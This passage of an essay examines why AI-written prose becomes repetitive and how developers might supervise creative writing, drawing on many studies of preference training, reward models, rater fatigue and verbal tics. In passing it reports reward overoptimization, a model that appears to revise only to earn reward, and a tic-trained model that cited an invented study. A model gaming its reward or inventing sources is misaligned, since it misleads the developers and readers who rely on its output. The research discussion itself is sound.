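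The best available test suggests that preference training doesn't add the phrase "rather than". The developers of Tülu 3, a small open model, released copies from each stage of its training. When these copies wrote papers from 2026 abstracts, they used the phrase 0.44 times per 1,000 words after supervised fine-tuning, 0.22 after preference training and 0.21 at the end of training. With 2019 abstracts, the rate stayed below 0.1 at every stage. The papers were short and rarely used the phrase, so the fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a rise. Tülu's preference data came from a language-model judge that favored the phrase only slightly. Commercial companies may have used data that favored it more, but they haven't released the copies needed to check.

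The annoyance labels have limits too. Both annotators co-wrote the paper and expected the newer uses to annoy them more. Another researcher labeled 51 uses and found no increase, with 12 of 16 annoying in the 2019 papers and 17 of 26 in a random sample from 2026. The team left those labels out of its analysis. The evidence for a rise in annoyance therefore depends on two people's labels, although the rise in frequency is well established.

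### Does exposure make a style grate?

In July 2026, an OpenAI employee known as roon argued that the models' styles are basically fine and grate because people see them so often. On this view, an answer that annoys a heavy user would please a first-time user, and a human writer would soon become just as tiresome if their habits appeared in millions of texts a day. The psychology of mere exposure makes this plausible, since liking can rise with repetition and then fall after many repetitions.

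Readers' accounts often fit the idea that raters who see one answer at a time miss the effect of repetition. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* quotes a reader who says that after about ten samples from DeepSeek's R1 model, you can recognize its style on sight. Fowler (2026), in *LLM Voice*, writes that as his suspicion grows that a language model wrote a post, he loses the desire to read on, "sometimes to the point of revulsion". He also distrusts his ability to identify such prose, because he has heard younger people say some of the phrases that irritate him.

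Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, found a similar split among 20 NLP experts. The experts compared passages from research papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had improved, and overall rated the improved versions easier to understand and more exciting. But in their comments, they were negative about language models. They may have liked each text and disliked the repetition across texts, but they could equally have objected to the use of AI on principle.

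The "rather than" labels are evidence that exposure to the phrase doesn't fully explain the annotators' annoyance. They read uses from 2019 and 2026 in one shuffled series, so exposure alone should have made both sets annoy them about equally often, but the newer uses annoyed them far more often.

The newer uses also differ in content. The annoying ones tend to praise what the author chose and disparage what the author rejected, which is sometimes a position no competent researcher would hold. In a second sample, about 11% of the uses in 2026 papers, and none in 2019 papers, name a claim only to disown it. Across that whole sample, which included papers by GPT models, the first annotator found 52% of these disavowals annoying, compared with 9% of other uses. The second annotator found 21% of the disavowals and 5% of other uses annoying.

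Annoyance also didn't clearly build up during the labeling. The first annotator felt it was growing, but marked almost the same share of 2026 uses as annoying in both batches. The second annotator's share rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches, which they labeled on different days, but stayed flat within each. Neither annotator found a use more annoying when another "rather than" was nearby. But both had reviewed papers for years and may have tired of the phrase before they started, so these labels can't show whether annoyance builds up in a new reader.

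*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) comes closer to an experiment on repeated reading. Participants judged a series of pairs, each with one human text and one AI text, and some received feedback on their guesses about which was which. They found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, and feedback made no significant difference. Practice at spotting AI text therefore didn't stop people from finding it readable. But a text can be easy to read and still be tiresome, and one session is much shorter than months of daily use.

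In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people who use AI writing tools every day reported feeling more comfortable reading generated text than less frequent users did. If repeated exposure simply tired readers, daily users would be less comfortable. But the comparison wasn't planned in advance, and people who strongly dislike the style are unlikely to become daily users.

Some heavy users seek repetition. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that over a third of more than 500,000 English ChatGPT conversations involved generating fiction. A small number of heavy users dominated these conversations, and some requested nearly the same story for months. One user asked in more than 30 conversations for stories about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to prevent her parents' marriage.

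Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some of these users may have been trying to fix a story they didn't like, but think that many enjoyed the endless variations. People also reread favorite books and replay songs. But Meredith's author chose what to repeat and kept changing the details, unlike someone who meets the same unrequested phrase in a work email, a recipe and a eulogy. Readers may find repetition pleasant when they control it and irritating when they don't, but none of these studies tested this.

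### Other reasons for the dislike

Exposure could also work indirectly, by teaching people to recognize AI prose, which they then dislike because of its source. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that people rate creative writing lower once they learn that AI wrote some or all of it, and that this bias was hard to reduce. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant thought a text was well written but lowered the rating after learning that AI was involved, because the text now felt as if it "lacked a soul".

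Stock phrases can have the same effect as a label. In the study of "rather than", two researchers who hadn't judged annoyance guessed whether people or models had written passages. They couldn't tell GPT's papers from those of 2019 better than chance, but both were more likely to suspect a model when a passage contained "rather than". Of the annotators who had judged annoyance, the second was more annoyed by papers that seemed to come from a model, but the first wasn't.

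Readers who identify AI prose by its tics will also remember a biased sample, because they count every irritating example and overlook AI text without the tics. Fowler knows of one piece that began as an AI draft, and after a professional editor had worked on it, he noticed no trace of the style. Readers who have unknowingly read many such pieces will think the style is more common in AI text than it is.

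The blog Putanumonit (2026) argues that AI prose is bad because the model has nothing it wants to tell anyone, an explanation that doesn't involve repetition. On this view, an AI slogan for a barbecue caterer, "where smoke meets soul", is awful because no thought about smoke or souls went into it. If so, a careful reader should dislike the slogan on first reading. The MFA-trained readers rejected prompted AI passages in blind comparisons, which is some evidence for this, although they may already have read plenty of AI prose. General readers slightly preferred the same kind of passages, so any emptiness didn't put most of them off at first.

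An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to read different numbers of texts containing a phrase, then have everyone judge the same new pair of texts, one with the phrase and one without. A comparison group would first read equally many texts without the phrase, to rule out tiredness. Researchers would also tell half the readers that people wrote all the texts, to measure how much of the dislike depends on suspecting AI. If exposure is the cause, readers should like the phrase less the more often they have seen it, whatever they believe about its source. If the prose is simply empty, careful readers should dislike it from the first text.

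### Goodhart's law or the wrong question?

In the invented example, fresh raters who each see the device once choose it as often as the reward predicts, so the reward passes the fresh-rater test. It correctly predicts which of two answers raters think is better. But nobody asked the raters whether people will still enjoy the model's prose after a month, which developers presumably also care about.

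If lasting enjoyment is the goal, this is also a case of Goodhart's law, specifically extremal Goodhart. Using the device more often raises both the score and the reader's total enjoyment while the device is rare, but once training has made it common, further use still raises the score and lowers enjoyment.

So repetition can be both at once, but "the wrong question" is the more useful description because it suggests a remedy. Better data or a larger model can help when a reward model mispredicts raters' choices. Here, more ratings of the same kind would only measure the 0.2 more precisely, so developers would need judgments of many answers together.

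Juzek and Ward suggest that models overuse certain words partly because raters and chatbot users expect different things. Repetition could cause the same mismatch even if raters and users were the same people. Someone could prefer a phrase when rating a single answer, then tire of it as a user after seeing it in many answers, so hiring raters who resemble users more closely wouldn't be enough.

Sometimes the person who approves a phrase never sees it repeated. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and about half of those who did said that it expressed their opinion better than their own had. Each of them was judging one paragraph. An editor who receives 50 such paragraphs may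 find the same phrase in most of them, but even complete records of the writers' satisfaction would not show the editor's irritation.

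## How should creative writing be supervised, given these causes?

Developers who want less uniform prose need to know which step produced it. A more accurate reward model helps if the current one predicts raters' choices poorly. If it already predicts them well, making it more accurate will lead to the same prose, and developers will have to change the question they ask raters, the pool of raters or the training goal.

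Fixing one step may also have little visible effect if another is still broken. Suppose 60% of raters prefer style A to style B, the reward model predicts 80%, and the reference model writes both equally often. With β = 0.1, the optimal model under the training objective favors A by about a million to one. Correcting the reward model's prediction to 60% lowers the odds to about 58 to one, so the model still writes A about 98% of the time. A developer who looked only at the prose might wrongly conclude that the reward model had been accurate.

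| Cause | Remedy | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model mispredicts raters | Rate the trained model's recent outputs, or stop training earlier | Fresh raters choose later outputs as often as predicted |
| Quick choices favor familiar text | Give raters more time, or learn from skilled editors | Raters who reread slowly still prefer the new outputs |
| Raters' taste differs from readers' | Recruit from the intended audience | Other members of that audience prefer the new outputs |
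| One reward covers readers who disagree | Change the aggregation rule, or let readers choose a style | Each group likes its version better than the shared one |
| Training exaggerates slight preferences | Use an objective that preserves diversity | Rarer styles return, and readers like them |
| Fine-tuning examples are too alike | Add examples from more sources | Variety rises before any training on ratings |
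| Raters don't see repetition | Ask about many answers, after repeated reading | Readers still like the prose after weeks of use |

Several of these remedies need judgments that developers don't usually collect.

### Learning from editors

In an ordinary comparison, a rater has to choose between two answers even if both are bad, whereas an editor can write a better one. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 paragraphs written by language models and then improved by expert writers, with about eight edits each. The paragraphs were 150 to 400 words long and included fiction and nonfiction. Each pair supplied a preference, always for the edited version, and a quality score from 1 to 10 for each version. The most accurate reward model was trained on both the preferences and the scores.

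The team tested it on 4,729 pairs from five datasets. The table compares its accuracy with that of Pangram, the AI detector, when the text that looks less like AI counts as the better one:

| Pairs | Judges | Edit-trained reward | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI passages | Experts | 99.8% | 100% |
| Long stories | Experts | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6% | 56.5% |
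| Acclaimed authors and MFA students | Experts | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot Arena answers | Site visitors | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The edit-trained reward averages 74.3%, but the first dataset inflates that figure, because a program that only recognizes AI text gets every pair in it right. Without that dataset, the average is 67.9%. The comparison of acclaimed authors with students is better evidence that the reward model learned something about quality, since people wrote both passages. But seven Llama models that the team trained on the same edits scored only 36–54% on those pairs, so the result depends heavily on the network and training method.

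The reward trained on experts' edits predicted visitors' votes no better than chance. Editors may value different things than visitors do. The votes are also hard to predict, since none of the systems tested reached 60% accuracy, and visitors may have voted on something other than the writing. Either way, a developer who replaced visitors' votes with experts' edits would be choosing a different goal, and the new reward would not measure visitors' preferences any more accurately.

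Nine writers from MFA programs then ranked three versions of each of 100 passages: a first draft by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, the AI edit of that draft that the reward model scored highest out of 20, and an edit picked at random from those it scored at least as high as the draft. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the top-scoring edit. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward model's selection.

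The writers agreed with the reward model's preference 66% of the time. When its scores for two versions differed by half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. Agreement rose to 72.2% when the gap was more than one point and 80% when it was more than three. In the experiment with imitated authors, two MFA-trained readers agreed with each other about 70% of the time, so the model may agree with writers nearly as often as a second expert would, though that experiment used different passages.

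Picking the best of 20 is light optimization, since it shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln 20 − 19/20, or about 2 nats. The study didn't train a language model against the reward for thousands of steps, which is when overoptimization would be most likely to appear. Agreement with experts also doesn't show that the edited passages became less alike. If the editors always cut the same things, a model trained on their edits could learn a new uniform style.

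The researchers supplied some of the taste in a later version of the reward themselves. They added paragraphs by five prize-winning authors, all scored 10, and paragraphs that MFA students had published in literary magazines, all scored 7.5. This version gave other passages by acclaimed authors a median of 8.9 and passages by language models medians of 4.8 to 6.6. The ranking may well be right, but the researchers had decided in advance that prize-winning prose deserved the top score.

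### Judging many answers together

Editors who improve one passage at a time can miss repetition as easily as raters can. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) instead showed three annotators five answers from each of two systems, side by side, and asked which set was better in diversity, quality and overall creativity. For overall creativity, the annotators preferred the paper's new system to an ordinary instruction-trained model 70.3% of the time.

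Annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.72 for creativity but only 0.42 for diversity. The paper suggests that some annotators were thinking of different words and others of different structures or meanings. A narrower question about diversity should help. *RISE-RL* (2026) has an AI judge compare two sets of six stories for variety of expression, such as perspective, tone and imagery. The instructions tell the judge to ignore similarities that the prompt requires and which set contains the best single story. Somebody still has to check quality separately, because a set of bad stories could win by being more varied.

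A rater who sees only answers to one prompt also can't spot a habit that runs across prompts. To notice that every heroine is called Elara, a rater needs to read stories written for different requests. Comparing two sets of 20 passages, each 150 words long, means reading 6,000 words. That takes about 24 minutes at 250 words a minute, compared with just over a minute for one pair. Developers could more easily use such judgments as an occasional check than as their main source of training data.

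If they did train on them, they would have to divide one verdict among many answers. They could credit each answer with the difference it makes to the set. In the earlier invented example, a device adds 0.20 to a reader's liking the first time and 0.05 less with each further use. If nine of 20 answers contain the device, each of the nine gets −0.20 for it, because removing it from one answer would raise the reader's total by 0.20. A rater who saw one of those answers alone would give it +0.20 for the device. Each answer with the device would get +0.15 if only two contained it, and zero if five did.

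A developer can also supervise writing without raters by comparing a collection of outputs with a collection of human texts. The blog post *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning learns from one text at a time, so the model doesn't learn how often a feature should appear across texts. Its author, a solo developer called Rosmine, trained small Qwen models on 185,000 web documents. After ordinary fine-tuning at a fairly low temperature, 53.3% of a model's texts had three sentences in a row that started with the same word, compared with 17.4% of human texts. Distribution Fine Tuning reduced this to 18.6%. An AI judge preferred its output to the human text in 40% of comparisons, up from about 25% for the best ordinary version.

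However, 8.1% of the new model's texts contained stray non-English characters, compared with 0.1% of the human ones. Rosmine keeps the method secret and says the demonstration model is unlikely to do as well at creative writing, because its training data were web documents. The approach also still depends on taste, since a model that matches a collection of human texts reflects the taste of whoever chose them.

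Judgments after repeated reading are harder to find. A reviewer for the newsletter Every writes that the first few AI pieces cause no concern, but the same moves keep appearing until the reader stops taking in the words. Developers could recruit people to read a model's stories for a month and compare their choices in the first and last weeks. No reward model for creative writing described so far was trained on such data.

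### Written criteria and AI judges

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) separates how well an output fits the request from how good it is. Creative professionals first choose between two outputs without a scoring guide and explain why. They then rate outputs on scales that include prompt-following and taste. The paper describes taste as what distinguishes work a creative "would choose rather than merely accept". With separate scores, a developer can see whether a model is getting better at following prompts but worse on taste, or the reverse.

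A total score can hide weaknesses in creativity and phrasing. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature graded six student essays and 24 AI essays on a 100-point scale. The AI essays got higher totals, mainly for organization and formal features, but the student essays had the highest average or tied for it on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing. The sample is tiny and the graders agreed only weakly on those three criteria, but a reward based on the total would still have favored the AI essays.

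Developers often have a language model judge writing against written criteria because human judges are slow and expensive. In *R2-Write* (2026), an AI judge uses such criteria to compare a model's answer with a high-quality reference text, and the result becomes the reward. The model can earn more for reflecting on and revising its draft, but only if the final answer has already earned a positive reward. Otherwise it could be rewarded for only appearing to revise carefully. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains an AI judge to explain its view of a story before choosing, and reports 68% agreement with human judgments of creativity.

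Clear criteria don't guarantee that an AI judge will apply them as people do. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI judges came closest to human raters when a criterion described something visible in the text. When a criterion's meaning seemed to depend on other texts or on the raters' habits, every language model tested differed from the raters in the same direction. For example, raters may grade a learner's essay against other learners' essays, which the judge hasn't seen. The paper also lists shared training and a reluctance to give top marks as possible causes, but its data can't separate them.

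Originality is hard to judge from a single story. "Her heart hammered against her ribs" is a good sentence on its own, but many other stories contain it. An AI judge that sees only one story has to rely on its own sense of what is common, which may be the same sense that led the writing model to choose the phrase. Adding more AI judges wouldn't help much if they all err in the same direction, but showing the judge a sample of the writing model's other stories might.

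### Fresh raters during training

Developers can check any reward during training against the judgments of new people. Automatic scores are a poor substitute for those judgments. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) tests a method that combines a base model with its chat-trained version. On an automatic measure of quality, the combination scored 5.85 and the chat model 5.93, a negligible difference. On one set of prompts, however, human raters gave the combination 4.04 and the chat model 2.83. A developer relying on the automatic measure would have missed this large improvement, and could miss an equally large decline.

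At two minutes per comparison, a check with 1,000 comparisons takes about 33 hours of raters' time, which costs little compared with training a large model. If ten checks each compare two equally good copies, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, meaning a result outside its 95% margin, so a check with a surprising result is worth repeating before stopping the training.

Comparing each copy only with the one before it can also miss a slow decline. Suppose raters choose the newer copy 48% of the time at each of ten checks. With 1,000 comparisons per check, every result is within the 3-point margin of error around a tie. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, the ten losses add up to a gap of 0.80 in log-odds, so raters would choose the last copy over the first only about 31% of the time. Each check should therefore include the copy that raters have liked best so far.

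Raters won't reliably notice a new verbal habit in these pairs, but developers could find one by having a computer count words and phrases in the output of every saved copy of the model. They could then ask people about those whose use has grown fastest. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it discovered why its models kept mentioning goblins. The company says the investigation led to new tools for auditing model behavior.

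### Removing one habit at a time

The obvious fix for a known habit is to train it away. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a report by the marketing firm Graphite, illustrates how this works out over successive models. It compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 by nine models on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and well-known AI expressions, such as "delve", 29% less often. But it used corrective phrasing, such as "rather than" and "not just", about 12 times as often as people.

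The firm found about 3,700 overused words and phrases in Astra's articles, slightly more than in articles by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Only 45% of the expressions overused by either model were overused by both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Astra's overall mix of words was also slightly further from human writing than Sol's. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, was closer to human writing than Claude Opus 4.

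These counts show that new habits can appear as old ones fade, but they don't establish that removing the old ones caused the new ones, or how much readers mind. An expression counts as a "tell" because a model overuses it, whether or not anyone dislikes it. Rosmine's counts suggest that much of the difference between model and human writing is in words nobody would list as tells. In one ordinary fine-tuned model, ten common tokens, including "the" and "is", accounted for 87% of the squared distance between its word frequencies and those of human writers.

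In one small experiment, training a model to avoid certain habits gave it a new one. Kannike (2026), in *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out*, scored a small open model by its weighted count of listed habits, such as em dashes and groups of three, per 1,000 words. The original model scored 121. After two rounds of training on answers selected for low scores, it scored 9.9 but wrote badly. An opinion piece took no position, a piece on houseplants cited an invented study, and the model joined sentences with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as before. Kannike traced the joined sentences to his own instructions, in which he had recommended those words to the model that wrote the training answers.

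He then kept only answers that also did what the prompt asked, such as stating an opinion early. The final model scored 12.5, and the share of its answers that passed those checks rose from 60% to 80%, close to the original model's 78%. Kannike still calls the voice flat, and no readers have compared the versions blind. The list of habits was a proxy for good writing and, as Goodhart's law would predict, the version with the lowest score was worse than one that scored slightly higher.

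To remove goblins from its models' answers, OpenAI withdrew the reward that favored them, retired the "Nerdy" personality and filtered training data that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which a ban on the word "goblin" would have missed. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to avoid mentioning these creatures. An instruction like this can keep a word out of answers, but it doesn't remove whatever made the model favor it.

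### Models trained for writing

Laboratories say less about training models for prose than for code. In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had trained a model that was "really good" at creative writing, and posted its story about AI and grief. The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* reports that the story divided readers. Altman's opinion of one story doesn't show what the company rewarded, or whether the model would write a different story next time.

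The essay in Interconnects is more informative because Lambert helps train the Olmo models. He writes that many on his team think versions with lower scores on two popular chat evaluations suit their needs better. Choosing those versions means deciding what the model should be good at, and predicting the votes behind such rankings more accurately wouldn't help with that. He also says that no company is close to giving up ability in math or coding for slightly better prose. GPT-4.5, which by most accounts wrote a little better than its predecessors, was too slow and expensive to keep. Lambert expects someone will eventually build a model only for writing, with a strong personality and new training from start to finish.

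A new laboratory that blames training for the sameness of AI prose has since built a model focused on writing. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (August 2026) reviewed the model and found its writing less predictable "but not necessarily any better". One informal review can't settle how good the model is, but its finding is consistent with uniformity and poor quality having partly separate causes. Making rare choices more likely restores variety, but the model still needs some way to tell which rare choices are good.

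### Readers who like familiar prose

Many people may not want any of this. Lambert says literary prose would be worse for most of what he uses AI for. In *AI #176 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi finds Claude's prose increasingly tough to read, but asks whether the people who care are the odd ones. In *This Essay is 10% AI Generated*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, the investor Danco (2026) suggests that readers who say they dislike AI writing may prefer it in practice. General readers slightly preferred AI passages to those by MFA writers, which supports this view, and experts have no obvious right to overrule them.

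The objection is strong for emails, summaries and instructions, where a familiar phrase saves the reader effort. It is a weaker defense of current models' style. The same general readers liked AI prose considerably more when the models had been trained on an author's books. Clark and colleagues also found that recent models overuse constructions that tend to slow readers down, so wanting prose to be easy to read is a reason to change that style. Continued use of a chatbot doesn't show that people like how it writes, because they may have chosen it for something else, such as its code.

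Individual choices also don't reflect harms that fall on everyone. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study by Sourati and colleagues, warns that more similar writing could hide clues to a person's identity, personality and mental health. A writer who accepts a smoother paragraph has no reason to take that into account. But this is a reason to preserve differences between writers, which replacing one standard style with the one experts prefer wouldn't do.

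A default that users can change is a reasonable compromise, but people tend to keep defaults. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, people edited the AI paragraphs so much less often and less extensively than expected that the researchers dropped their plan to analyze the amount of editing and recorded only whether people had edited at all. Most users will probably leave a style setting alone too, so developers can't justify a poor default by saying that users can change it.

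The default could depend on the request. Plain, familiar prose suits a question about a tax form. For a story with no stated style, a model could offer three short openings and continue the one the reader picks. This adds a few hundred words of reading, far less than three complete stories would, and it doesn't rely on people's descriptions of their taste, which predict their choices poorly. When a system tries to imitate a user's voice, the user should decide whether it has succeeded. Connor Baumler, a researcher quoted by UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, warns against using an automated measure to tell people that a text doesn't sound like them.

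An optional style can also spread to a model's default answers, as the goblins did. During training, mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the "Nerdy" personality. A developer who trains an optional lyrical style should therefore count lyrical habits in ordinary answers before and after training, and have fresh raters check those answers too.
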